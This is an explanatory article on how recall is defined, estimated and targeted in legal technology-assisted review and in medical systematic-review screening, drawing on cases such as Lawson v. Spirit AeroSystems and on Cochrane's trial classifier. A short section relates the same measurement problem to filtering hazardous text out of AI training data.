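# Recall targets and validation protocols in legal discovery and systematic reviews, and their use for filtering AI training data

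## Finding rare documents in large collections: the problem and the vocabulary

Lawyers and medical researchers often need to find a small number of relevant documents in a collection too large for anyone to read in full. A company facing a lawsuit may hold millions of emails, of which a few thousand bear on the dispute. A team reviewing the evidence for a treatment may start from ten thousand article abstracts and end with thirty usable studies. Both groups now use software to decide which documents people will read, and both have had to settle how much of the relevant material a search must find and how to show that it found that much. AI developers have begun to face a similar task when they remove dangerous text from training data. The main measure in all three settings is recall, the share of the relevant documents in a collection that a search or filter finds. Medical writers call it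 sensitivity. Recall is hard to measure, and the people running a search can misjudge it badly.

The best-known evidence of such misjudgment comes from a lawsuit in the 1980s. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested a database that lawyers were to use in defending a large corporation. The database held just under 40,000 documents, roughly 350,000 pages, and ran on STAIRS, an IBM program that retrieved every document containing a chosen word or combination of words. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries, sent the lawyers copies of the retrieved documents, and revised the queries until the lawyer stated in writing that the search was satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.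 The lawyers had set that figure themselves and considered it essential to the defence.

To check the figure, Blair and Maron had to look for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be unmanageably large. Instead, they chose portions of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents and sampled those at random. The lawyers judged the samples without being told that their searches had not retrieved these documents. Blair and Maron scored 40 requests and used the other 11 to check the method. Recall over the 40 averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Each figure is an upper limit because relevant documents outside the sampled portions were not counted.

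The lawyers did not notice what was missing because they saw only the documents the searches retrieved, and on average 79% of those were relevant. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers took the quality of the retrieved documents as a sign of completeness, and looked for evidence of this. Searches that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt did contain a higher share of relevant documents, 85.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Having the lawyers run the searches themselves did not clearly help either. On five requests, they reached 15.2% recall, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals. That difference was also not significant, but five requests were too few to settle the question.

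The searches failed mostly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the queries contained the word "accident". Employees who might have been to blame had written of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and one set of minutes opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. In another search, the evaluators spent more than 40 hours tracing one technical system through five names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

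Narrowing the queries reduced recall further. A single common word could retrieve over 10,000 documents, so searchers required other words to appear as well, and each added word excluded the relevant documents that lacked it. Blair and Maron gave the example of a query that requires five words, where the searcher has a 0.7 chance of thinking of each word and a relevant document has a 0.7 chance of containing it. If all these chances are independent, the probability that the query retrieves a relevant document is 0.7^10, or just under 3%.

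Current software does not depend on a searcher guessing the right words, so the study is poor evidence about its recall. It is still good evidence that experienced, careful people can be confident about recall and wrong. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars, which helps explain why few others have checked a working system so thoroughly.

### Discovery and systematic reviews

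In US civil litigation, each side can formally request documents from the other during a stage called discovery. The party that receives a request must search its own files and hand over the responsive documents, meaning those relevant to the request, unless they are privileged, as confidential exchanges with a lawyer usually are. The producing party therefore pays for a search that may help its opponent. If the search misses a document, the opponent lacks that evidence and may never learn that it existed. If the omission is found, the producing party may have to search again, and a court can sanction it for an inadequate search.

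The law requires a reasonable search for documents, not a perfect one, according to EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which more than 50 practitioners helped to draft. The guidelines also cite a 2012 RAND Corporation estimate that reading and coding documents accounts for 73% of discovery costs. Most arguments about recall in litigation are fundamentally about that expense.

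A systematic review answers a medical question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, by collecting every study that meets criteria fixed beforehand. Researchers run broad searches in bibliographic databases, then screen the results, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full text of those that remain. Usually two people screen each record independently. The researchers want to find everything because the review is their own work, and doctors, patients and the panels that write treatment guidelines will use it. Missing a study can shift the estimated effect of a treatment, particularly when few trials exist or the missed trials had different results from the rest. These reasons partly explain why medical reviewers commonly expect recall of about 95%, while litigants commonly accept about 70% to 80%.

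### Four measures from one table

Suppose that a collection holds 100,000 documents, that 1,000 of them are relevant, and that a search selects 2,000.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Not selected | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The documents in the second row, which nobody will read, form the null set. The columns need somebody's decision about what counts as relevant; the judgments that an evaluator treats as correct are the reference standard. Four measures follow from the counts:

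- Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search selected: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant: 800 of 2,000, or 40%.
- Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is relevant: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%.
- The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant after all: 200 of 98,000, or about 0.2%.

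The legal field uses these measures today. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for a document-review product, lists the same four.

Accuracy, the share of all documents that the search classified correctly, is a more familiar measure but is useless here. In the table it is 98.6%, since the search classified 800 relevant and 97,800 irrelevant documents correctly. A search that selected nothing would score higher, at 99%, because it would be right about all 99,000 irrelevant documents, even though it found no relevant ones. Small differences in accuracy can also hide large differences in the reading required. Bill Dimm, writing on the measurement of legal searches, describes two algorithms with accuracies of 98.2% and 98.6%, where the first requires ten times as much reading as the second to reach 75% recall.

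The elusion rate also needs care, because it means little unless the prevalence is known. It is 0.2% for the search in the table above, but a search of the same collection that selected nothing would have a rate of only 1%. EDRM/Duke Law's guidelines contain a worked example with the same recall (80%) and precision (40%) in a collection of a million documents, of which 10% are relevant. The elusion rate there is 2.5%, about twelve times as high, although the search finds the same share of the relevant documents.

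Precision is easy to measure because somebody can read the 2,000 selected documents and count the relevant ones. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator is all 1,000 relevant documents in the collection, and 200 of those are among 98,000 that nobody has read. Reading all 98,000 would defeat the purpose of the search, so in practice reviewers have to estimate the denominator from a random sample. That estimate is imprecise when relevant documents are rare. A sample of 1,000 documents from this null set would contain two relevant ones on average. About one such sample in eight would contain none, which, taken at face value, would mean that recall was 100%.

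Larger samples help, but only up to a point. The guidelines accompanying The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a set of procedures for checking legal reviews, warn that when prevalence is extremely low, there may be no sample size that is both affordable and informative. Blair and Maron had earlier run into the same difficulty and given up on sampling their whole database.

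### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is document review in which a model trained on human relevance decisions ranks or classifies the remaining documents. Its vocabulary was inconsistent when courts first encountered it. In *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2013) complained that the industry used several names for the same thing, including "predictive coding" and "computer-assisted review", and gave some terms more than one meaning. Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, later classified TAR methods by how the model learns, and their classification is now widely used.

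In every version, the legal team first gathers the documents, and software converts the text of each into a set of features, chiefly its words and phrases and how often they occur. A person then labels some documents relevant or not relevant, and a learning algorithm finds which features tend to go with which label. After that, the methods divide into two main forms.

In the older form, which vendors market as TAR 1.0, the team trains the model and then applies it once to everything. EDRM/Duke Law describe the usual sequence:

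1. A lawyer labels a random sample of perhaps 400 to 2,000 documents, the control set. The team keeps it apart from the training documents, and uses it to estimate prevalence and to test the model.
2. Reviewers label a separate batch of training documents. They may choose these themselves or draw them at random, or the software may pick the ones that it is least sure about.
3. The model learns from the batch and then classifies the control set, and the team compares its output with the lawyer's labels.
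4. The team repeats the second and third steps until further training no longer improves the match by much.
5. The finished model ranks the whole collection. The team chooses a cut-off in the ranking, low enough to reach the recall it wants, and everything below the cut-off goes unread.

A badly trained model can still reach a recall target under this procedure, but the team has to set the cut-off lower and accept many more irrelevant documents above it, which makes the review more expensive. The procedure's weak point is the control set. At 1% prevalence, a control set of 2,000 documents contains about 20 relevant ones, so each one moves the recall estimate by five percentage points.

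The newer form, continuous active learning or TAR 2.0, combines training and review in a single process. The team needs only a few relevant documents to start, which a keyword search can normally find. The model ranks the collection, reviewers read the top documents, and the model uses their decisions to rank the unread documents again. This cycle repeats until the top-ranked documents include few or no relevant ones. In a collection of 200,000 documents with 20,000 relevant, a team aiming for 80% recall would have to read at least 16,000 documents, and somewhat more in practice because no ranking is perfect. By the end, a person has read every document the team plans to hand over, which doesn't always happen when the model is trained only once.

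Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, favour the continuous form, which they developed and use in their practice. EDRM/Duke Law take no side. They write in their guidelines that the better choice depends partly on prevalence, because the control set makes the train-once method expensive when relevant documents are rare, while the continuous method may require more reading when they are plentiful.

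Neither form can recover a document that the team discarded before the software processed it. Legal teams routinely narrow a collection by date, employee or search term, and they often set aside files with too little text for the software to analyse. Grossman and Cormack object that many teams then measure recall only over the documents that remain. If search terms keep 70% of the relevant documents and the model finds 80% of those, the team can report 80% recall despite having found only 56% of the relevant documents in the original collection. The lower number is end-to-end recall, which counts losses at every stage that discards documents.

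Software for screening medical abstracts uses the same ranking loop as continuous active learning. A reviewer marks a title and abstract for inclusion or exclusion, and the model updates its ranking and presents the record it now ranks as most likely to qualify. The collections are smaller, usually thousands of records rather than millions, and researchers often start with a few known eligible studies that can serve as the first examples. Some teams use the ranking only to bring relevant studies forward and still read everything. Teams that stop early save labour, but they also leave a null set of unread records.

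### The same gap in AI training data

A hazard filter removes documents carrying dangerous knowledge, such as weapons-related biology, from an AI model's training data, so that the model has less opportunity to learn it. The filter checks each document, for instance against a list of terms or with a trained classifier, and discards those it flags. Its developer can estimate the precision by reading a sample of the discarded documents. That sample isn't enough to estimate recall, which also depends on how many hazardous documents the filter missed, and those are scattered through a far larger body of text that nobody has read. In a lawsuit, the null set, including any relevant documents that were overlooked, stays in the producing party's files, whereas an AI developer trains the model on the filter's null set. Training collections can run to billions of documents, so even a very low elusion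 rate can leave many hazardous ones. An elusion rate of one in a million would leave a thousand hazardous documents among a billion remaining.

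## How much recall litigants must reach

No rule of US civil procedure specifies a recall figure. In federal courts, two parts of Federal Rule 26 determine how thorough a discovery search must be. Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign each discovery response, certifying that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes it is consistent with the rules and not unreasonable given the needs of the case, the discovery already done, the amount of money in dispute and the importance of the issues. Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to material that is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges weigh six factors to decide what is proportional: the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the documents would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

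The recall that a litigant must reach varies from case to case, and for a long time nobody measured it. Kate Bauer, writing in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, describes how courts used to accept a lawyer's word that a search had been reasonable unless the opponent could point to something missing. When TAR arrived, judges wanted statistics to show that it had worked, because they could not see how the software reached its decisions. They still avoided setting a required recall. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first published US opinion to approve TAR, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck declined to fix a stopping point in advance because it would depend on what the statistics showed.

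Judges have continued to leave the required level of recall unspecified. In 2017 a Massachusetts court let the defendants in *Davine v. Golub Corp.* stop reviewing documents once they decided in good faith that the burden of continuing outweighed the benefit, according to The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023). In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) complain that federal courts have discussed successful discovery too rarely and too narrowly for litigants to judge their own efforts by the decisions. Lawyers who negotiate over TAR still argue about recall percentages, and most often mention figures between 70% and 80%.

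### Where 75% came from

An early and unusually explicit argument for 75% came from a dispute over a snowstorm. In February 2010 three hangars collapsed at the Dulles Jet Center in Virginia, and insurers and others sued the operator, Landow Aviation, in the litigation known as *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*. Landow had about 250 gigabytes of files to search, which its lawyers thought could easily amount to more than two million documents. They wanted to use predictive coding, as they called TAR. Their opponents would not agree, so in April 2012 they asked the court to approve it. Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* compared three ways of making the first cut:

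| Method | Expected recall | Expected time and cost |
|---|---:|---|
| People read every document | 60% | 20,000 hours, $2 million |
| Keyword search | 20% | Cheaper than reading everything |
| Predictive coding | 75% or more | Under two weeks, about 1% of the cost of reading everything |

The recall figures came from published research, not from Landow's own files. The 20% for keywords was Blair and Maron's 1985 result. The other two came from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 analysis of results from the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of search experiments run by the US standards institute. In those experiments, manual reviewers found an average of 59.3% of the relevant documents, with a range of 25% to 80%, and software-assisted reviews found an average of 76.7%. The cost comparison covered only the initial selection of documents. Lawyers or paralegals would still have to read what the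 software selected before Landow handed anything over.

Landow then offered to keep going until a random sample showed recall of at least 75%. Its stated reason was that manual review, which courts had always accepted, averaged only 59.3%. That is a good reason to set the mark above 60%, but it doesn't explain why the mark should be 75% rather than 65%. 75% was just below the average the software had achieved in experiments. A footnote in the memorandum mentions that it was also the level Blair and Maron's lawyers had considered essential. In its argument, Landow didn't discuss how much evidence the parties needed to establish why the hangars fell.

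The target was also less demanding than it looked, because it applied to the documents that the software would retrieve for Landow's lawyers. The lawyers could still misjudge some of those documents, so the opponents might receive fewer than 75% of the relevant ones. Two weeks after Landow filed the memorandum, the court allowed it to use predictive coding.

The memorandum also cited research on how often reviewers disagree, which supports an argument that nobody can demonstrate very high recall. Recall is measured against somebody's judgments of relevance, and competent people judge differently. Suppose two reviewers each mark 100 documents in a collection as relevant, and 66 of these are the same. Measured against the second reviewer's judgments, the first has a recall of 66%, however careful both were. They agree on 66 of the 134 documents that either marked, or 49%, which is about the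 best agreement between professional searchers that Landow's lawyers could cite. If that is typical, a careful reviewer whose work is checked by another could not demonstrate 75% recall, let alone 95%.

Landow cited these figures only to argue against manual review, but they also apply to software, because it learns from one set of human judgments and a checker may apply another. The ceiling rises when the people who trained the software also judge the sample, because they are more likely to agree with themselves than with others. Landow proposed that its own side judge the sample and that its opponents be allowed to inspect the documents, except privileged and sensitive ones, and take disagreements to the court.

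The wider range of 70% to 80% has a similar history, in which lawyers gradually turned a description of what good software-assisted reviews achieved into an informal standard. The software-assisted reviews in Grossman and Cormack's study had recall between 67% and 86%. In 2014 an insurance company proposed a TAR process to a Nevada court and estimated that it would find 70% to 80% of the relevant documents, though the court rejected the proposal for other reasons. In 2018 Grossman, by then a court-appointed special master in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation, wrote that a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, though not the only sign of one. The Sedona Conference reports that by 2022 the parties in another antitrust case, *Diisocyanates*, were calling the range generally acceptable. The range was not based on any study of how often the missed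 documents would have changed the result of a case.

### Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems

Larry Lawson, the former chief executive of the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, sued the company over retirement payments, with $39 million to $53 million in dispute. Lawson had advised investors who were trying to replace board members at Arconic, one of Spirit's suppliers. Spirit considered this a breach of his promise not to work for competitors and stopped paying him. The case depended partly on whether Spirit and Arconic were in the same business. This was very hard to search for because, as Spirit's lawyers told the court, every document in the company related to its business.

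The parties began with keywords. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell told them to look for terms that would return at least 85% responsive documents, a target for precision, and warned that this would mean missing some responsive documents. Lawson's terms included "nut" and "procure". The parties never came close to the target, and in the last sample only 5.1% of the results were responsive. In September 2019 they stopped refining the terms and turned to a continuous active learning review of the 322,000 documents that the last set had returned. Lawson wanted this review. Spirit thought it would be a waste of money but went ahead on the understanding that it could later ask the court to make Lawson pay.

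The first of several orders in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, describes how the parties negotiated a recall target. They had not agreed on one when Spirit announced in November that it planned to stop at 65%. Lawson answered that 75% to 85% was more typical. Spirit estimated that reaching 85% would cost up to $35,000 more, and eventually agreed to 80% to avoid another motion. It reported 68.5% recall on 10 January 2020 and had reached 85% when it finished later that month.

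Lawson then asked for about 800 more documents that contract reviewers had marked as responsive but Spirit's law firm had not yet checked. Spirit estimated that checking and producing them would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Mitchell asked whether Lawson would pay, and he refused. In April she denied the request, finding no authority for what was effectively a demand for 100% recall.

Spirit also asked the court to charge Lawson for the whole review, and a second *Lawson* order (June 2020) granted this. Only 3.3% of the 322,000 documents were responsive. Spirit had produced 9,128 of the responsive ones, along with many irrelevant attachments, at an estimated cost of $600,000. In weighing proportionality, Mitchell found that the dispute was about money and had no wider public importance, which counted against extensive discovery. The expense was not necessarily unreasonable with tens of millions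 of dollars at stake. However, Spirit had already spent heavily on the same subject, and it had found more useful documents by interviewing employees and collecting their files than through the review. Mitchell concluded that the review had become disproportionate and that Lawson, who had insisted on it, should pay for it.

Mitchell set the final bill higher, at $754,029, in a third *Lawson* order (October 2020). By then Lawson had filed a motion for judgment without a trial, with 95 exhibits. One of them came from the review, and he used it to show when he had started to think about retiring. In two further *Lawson* orders, a district judge upheld the decision to charge Lawson (November 2020) and left the amount unchanged (October 2021).

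The higher recall target added little to the cost of the review, so the case is weak evidence against high targets. If 9,128 documents represented 85% of the total, moving from 65% to 85% brought in roughly 2,100. Spirit estimated the added cost at up to $35,000, or at most about $16 per document, compared with an average of $83 over the whole review. Most of the money went on the basic work of running a review, including storing the files, managing the project and paying people to read, in a collection where about one document in thirty was responsive. Even the 800 documents that Lawson failed to get would have cost less than the average, at $38 to $50 each, although Spirit had already paid for their first reading. Mitchell's main objection, that the documents were worth little to the case, would also have applied at a lower recall target.

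### In re Domestic Airline Travel

High recall can also burden the party that receives the documents. In *Domestic Airline Travel*, an antitrust class action, the parties agreed that a defendant using TAR would reach an estimated recall of at least 75%, and would try for more if it could do so "with a reasonable level of precision" and a reasonable amount of extra training. One business day before its deadline, the defendant reported 85% recall and 58% precision. According to The Sedona Conference, the plaintiffs then worked through the validation sample themselves and found 97.4% recall and 16.7% precision. By the time the defendant admitted its mistake, the plaintiffs had received millions of irrelevant documents.

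If the collection contained 1,000 relevant documents, a production with the reported figures would have had about 1,470 documents, including 850 relevant ones. With the true figures, it would have had about 5,830, including 974 relevant ones. The plaintiffs would have gained 124 relevant documents and more than 4,200 irrelevant ones, or about 34 irrelevant documents for each additional relevant one.

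The defendant argued that the plaintiffs had wanted high recall and had got what they bargained for. The court disagreed, because the agreement had made any recall above the minimum conditional on reasonable precision. It also found that only starting again would remove the excess, and that the 70 lawyers reviewing documents for the plaintiffs could not finish in time, so it gave the plaintiffs an extension.

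The agreement required 75% recall but only "reasonable" precision, so the defendant could easily meet the recall target while producing a collection that was very hard to use. A party that reads every document before handing it over has a reason to avoid this, because it pays for reading the irrelevant ones, but a party that hands over the software's selection unread can leave that expense to its opponent.

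### What the next relevant document costs

In a ranked review, people read the likeliest documents first, so each additional relevant document tends to require more reading than the one before. A simple model gives an idea of how fast the effort grows. Suppose that a large collection contains 10,000 relevant documents and that 80% of the documents at the very top of the ranking are relevant. Suppose also that this share falls in proportion to the number of relevant documents still unfound. At 75% recall, a quarter of them remain, so 20% of the next documents will be relevant. At 95% recall, only 4% will be. The number of documents that people must read to reach a recall of *R* is then

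(10,000 / 0.8) × ln(1 / (1 − *R*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table below prices the reading at the rates in *Lawson*, where contract reviewers got through about 26 documents an hour and most of them charged $55, or roughly $2.10 per document.

| Recall | Documents read in total | Relevant documents gained since the row above | Documents read per relevant document gained | Reading cost per relevant document gained |
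|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 17,300 | 7,500 | 2.3 | $5 |
| 85% | 23,700 | 1,000 | 6.4 | $14 |
| 95% | 37,400 | 1,000 | 13.7 | $29 |
| 99% | 57,600 | 400 | 50.3 | $106 |

Raising recall from 75% to 95% more than doubles the reading and finds 27% more relevant documents. Under the model's assumptions, reviewers must read about 8,700 documents each time they halve the number of relevant documents still missing, and each halving finds half as many relevant documents as the one before. At 95% recall, reviewers have read an average of about four documents for each relevant one found, but nearly fourteen for each of the last thousand.

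Proportionality depends on the cost of the next documents rather than the average cost, because a judge asked to order more searching has to compare the added expense with the added benefit. Whether $29 is too much to pay for a document depends on what it is likely to contain. In a $40 million dispute, $29 is trivial for evidence that nobody has seen before, but wasted on another copy of a familiar sales presentation. Recall does not measure this difference in value.

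Real reviews can be much less efficient than the model. In *Lawson*, people read 76,802 documents to produce 9,128 responsive ones, or more than eight for each one produced. Under the model, they would have read fewer than three for each at the same recall. A vague subject and low prevalence probably explain much of the gap. The parties could have estimated the early part of their own curve from the first few weeks of reading, and that estimate would have been a better basis for negotiation than a figure from another case.

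### A fixed number or a judgment for each case

A fixed recall target lets the producing party budget for the review and know when it has finished, and it lets the opponent check the result against a sample. In *Lawson*, where no target had been set, the parties discovered that they disagreed about recall only after the review had begun, and then spent two months negotiating. Lawson complained that a party allowed to stop at a target could hold back documents it had already found, which would encourage gamesmanship. Agreeing on the target before the review starts partly addresses this, because the producing party can't yet know which documents a given stopping point would leave out.

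The parties must also specify whether the number refers to end-to-end recall or to the TAR stage alone. In *Technology-Assisted Review*, which advises lawyers who request documents, Bays and Hazam (2016) say that many would accept 80% recall in the TAR stage, but warn that an earlier keyword search can make end-to-end recall far lower. They also list the required threshold among the questions that courts had not settled. It was still unsettled in 2024, when a federal court hearing a case brought by passengers required Uber to disclose its recall but declined to specify a percentage.

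Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, argue in the *Journal of Technology Law and Policy* against treating a review as complete when recall reaches a fixed threshold such as 75% or 80%. They give three reasons. First, the right level depends on the stakes, so a patent suit about core technical documents may need a different target from a routine employment dispute. Second, recall doesn't account for precision. A review with 95% recall and 10% precision delivers nine irrelevant documents for every relevant one. Third, recall is hard to measure directly.

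The first two reasons are persuasive, and *Lawson* and *Domestic Airline Travel* support them. The third is weaker as an objection to targets, because sampling uncertainty affects any claim about recall, including a claim that the search was reasonable. But a target does need to come with a statement about uncertainty. A sample that gives an estimate of 78% may be consistent with a true recall of 73%, so the parties have to decide whether the estimate itself or the lower end of its margin of error must reach 75%.

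Ahmadia and colleagues object to using a single recall target for every case. They advise legal teams to choose recall and precision targets, a confidence level and a margin of error before each review starts, and to write them down. A target agreed in advance for one case keeps most of the advantages of a fixed target, since both sides can still plan for it and check whether it was met. But it is less predictable from one case to the next, because the parties have to negotiate each time and may end up asking a judge to decide.

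Courts can also let the requesting party pay for more documents. In *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), the court ordered the city to use TAR to identify the 10,000 most relevant documents, and ruled that the plaintiff must pay the full cost of producing any others, including the lawyers' time. Under such an order, the requesting party decides whether more documents are worth the price. This works badly for a party that cannot afford to pay, and the first 10,000 documents might include nearly all the relevant ones or only a small part of them.

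## How much recall medical reviewers expect

Medical reviewers try to find every eligible study because missing even one can change the result. Most reviews of treatments end in a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools the results of separate studies into a single estimate. The pool is often small. Reviewers typically screen 2,000 to 5,000 abstracts, read 200 to 500 articles in full and keep a few dozen at most, according to *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews*. A single meta-analysis may include far fewer, because the studies don't all measure the same thing. Suppose five equally large trials find that a drug reduces strokes by 30%, 25%, 20%, 5% and 0%. The average is 16%, but reviewers who missed the last trial would report 20%.

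Publication bias makes one-sided gaps like this more likely. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that found an effect than one that found nothing, so the easiest studies to find tend to make the treatment look better than it is. Reviewers respond by searching several databases and looking for unpublished results. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, explain that guideline writers want reviews to miss as few studies as possible, both to limit publication bias and to give meta-analyses enough data to detect real effects. Screening every record can't recover a trial that never entered a database, but it does stop reviewers from adding their own bias by reading only some of the records.

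### Where 95% came from

The 95% convention began as a setting in an experiment. Cohen, Hersh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification*, tested software on 15 reviews of drug treatments to see how much reading it could have spared. Any program can save more reading by missing more studies, so a fair comparison has to hold recall constant. They held it at 95% and scored the software by a measure called work saved over sampling (WSS), which became the standard one:

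WSS = (TN + FN) / *N* − (1 − *R*)

Here *N* is the number of records and *R* is recall. TN (true negatives) is the number of irrelevant records left unread, and FN (false negatives) is the number of relevant records left unread. These unread records are the null set, so the first term is the share of the collection that nobody has to read. The second term subtracts the share of work reviewers could have saved without software. If they read the records in random order and stopped after 95% of them, they would find about 95% of the relevant studies and save 5% of the work.

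Suppose a search returns 4,000 records, 40 of them relevant, and reviewers working down a ranked list reach the 38th relevant one after reading 1,000 records. They leave 3,000 records unread, two of them relevant. The work saved is 3,000/4,000 − 0.05, or 0.70. Reading in random order would have taken about 3,800 records to reach the same 95% recall, so the ranking saved 2,800, or 70% of the collection. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the software saved some work in 11 of the 15 reviews and at least half the work in three.

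The formula works equally well at 90% or 99% recall, and the choice of 95% was not based on measuring how a review changes when 5% of its studies are missing. Later researchers mostly took the figure from earlier work. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) gives "previous studies" as its reason for using 95%. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) and *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) still score new software at 95% recall on Cohen and colleagues' drug reviews. Researchers had long assumed that 95% was enough to leave a review's findings unchanged, but Norman, Leeflang and colleagues knew of no test of this assumption before their own, *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019).

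Some researchers need 100% recall rather than 95%, according to *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020), which introduced the free screening program ASReview. The paper reports that in simulations the program saved an average of 83% of the work at 95% recall, and notes that this level of recall means missing 5% of the relevant records.

In a review with fewer than 20 eligible studies, a 95% recall target requires finding all of them, because missing even one puts recall below 95%. Slightly larger reviews can miss very few. One of the ASReview simulations used a review of post-traumatic stress with 38 eligible studies among 5,782 records. Missing one of the 38 leaves recall at 97%, and missing two takes it just below 95%.

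The savings reported at 95% recall also need some caution. The highest possible score falls as prevalence rises, from about 0.9 when 5% of the records are relevant to less than 0.5 when half are. Scores can also be unstable. In *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap*, rerunning one program with identical commands on a review of statins changed its score on the same portion of the data by up to 0.144. Every such score comes from a simulation in which the researchers already know how many records are relevant and can stop at exactly 95% recall, which a team conducting a new review can't do.

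### Cochrane's classifier and the 99% target

Cochrane, which has published more than 8,000 systematic reviews, set a stricter target of at least 99% recall for a tool it uses across many of them. About 90% of its reviews accept only randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Searches for these trials can return as many as 20 studies of other kinds for every real trial. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, built a classifier to discard those other studies before anybody reads them. Cochrane's Information Retrieval Methods Group made the 99% target a condition of adopting the classifier, and told the developers to put recall ahead of saving labour.

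The developers used a separate set of records for each stage of the work:

- They trained the classifier on 280,620 records from Embase, a medical database. Volunteers in a project called Cochrane Crowd had labelled these, and 20,454 reported trials.
- They chose its cut-off on 49,025 older records from Clinical Hedges, a collection whose compilers had checked the full text of every article. Of these, 1,587 reported trials.
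- They tested the result on the studies included in 4,296 published Cochrane reviews.

The classifier scores each record on how likely it is to report a trial. To set the cut-off, the team ranked the Clinical Hedges records by score, calculated recall at every position in the ranking, and took the score at which recall reached 99%. That cut-off discarded 58% of the records. Only about one in twelve of the rest reported a trial, so people still had to read many records that didn't.

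Clinical Hedges was a difficult dataset to use for setting the cut-off. It was compiled in 2000 and 2001, when authors described their methods less consistently in abstracts, and some of its abstracts give no sign that the article reports a trial. A cut-off low enough to catch 99% of its trials could be expected to catch a larger share in clearer records. In the final test, where the records were clearer, the classifier missed 224 of 44,007 studies, a recall of 99.5%.

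That result excludes short records, meaning those with a title under 15 characters or an abstract under 400. This exclusion removed about a quarter of the studies. When Thomas and colleagues put them back, the classifier missed 3,600 of 58,283 studies and recall fell to 93.8%. By subtraction, it missed nearly a quarter of the studies with short records. Cochrane sends such records to human screeners, and Thomas and colleagues assume that the screeners miss nothing.

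Other features of the test also affect the 99.5% figure. The team counted a study as lost only if the classifier rejected every report of it, reasoning that one surviving report would alert the reviewers. The test set contained only studies that Cochrane's reviewers had already found, so it could not reveal trials that both they and the classifier missed. However, some of the records were editorials or letters, which the classifier was right to reject. The 224 lost studies were mostly older and affected 178 reviews, about 4% of the total. Thomas and colleagues did not check whether losing them would have changed any review's findings.

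Moberg and Gornitzki (2025) got a similar result in an independent test, described in *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*. They ran the classifier on 1,103 trials from reports by the Swedish agency where they work. The classifier missed four, none of which mentioned a randomised design in the title or abstract. Two standard keyword filters missed 14 and 17. However, in three sample searches, the classifier left an average of 34% more records to screen than the filters did.

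Cochrane's higher target makes sense because losses at this first stage affect the many reviews that rely on the classifier, and later screening adds to them. If reviewers then find 95% of the relevant studies among the records the classifier keeps, end-to-end recall is 94%, compared with 90% if the classifier's recall were also 95%. The target was also unusually achievable, because whether an article reports a randomised trial is a clearer question than whether it bears on a particular treatment. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that few other study designs have such good data for training and testing.

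### What missed studies do to the result

Because recall counts every study equally, *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) proposes judging screening software by how far the missing studies change the review's outcome. Norman and colleagues had already tried something similar with reviews of diagnostic tests. Such reviews pool two figures: a test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with a disease whom it detects, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. (Sensitivity here describes the medical test, not the search for studies.)

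They took 48 Cochrane reviews and recalculated the 400 meta-analyses in them that had at least three studies in PubMed, a large medical database. A simulated screener worked through each review's records in the order set by a continuous active learning program, adapted from a method of Cormack and Grossman. Whenever the screener found another relevant study, Norman and colleagues recalculated the pooled estimate and measured its distance from the estimate based on all the studies:

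error = √[(difference in sensitivity)² + (difference in specificity)²]

They then repeated the exercise with the records in random order.

At 95% recall, the average error was 0.1 percentage points with the ranked list and 0.2 with random order. Much lower recall was often enough to keep the error within 2 points, the average discrepancy Norman and colleagues had found when trying to reproduce the published estimates. When they applied a set of stopping rules to the main meta-analysis in each review, screening ended after 30% of the records on average, with 70% recall and an error of 1.3 points. Some estimates stayed within 2 points at 30% recall.

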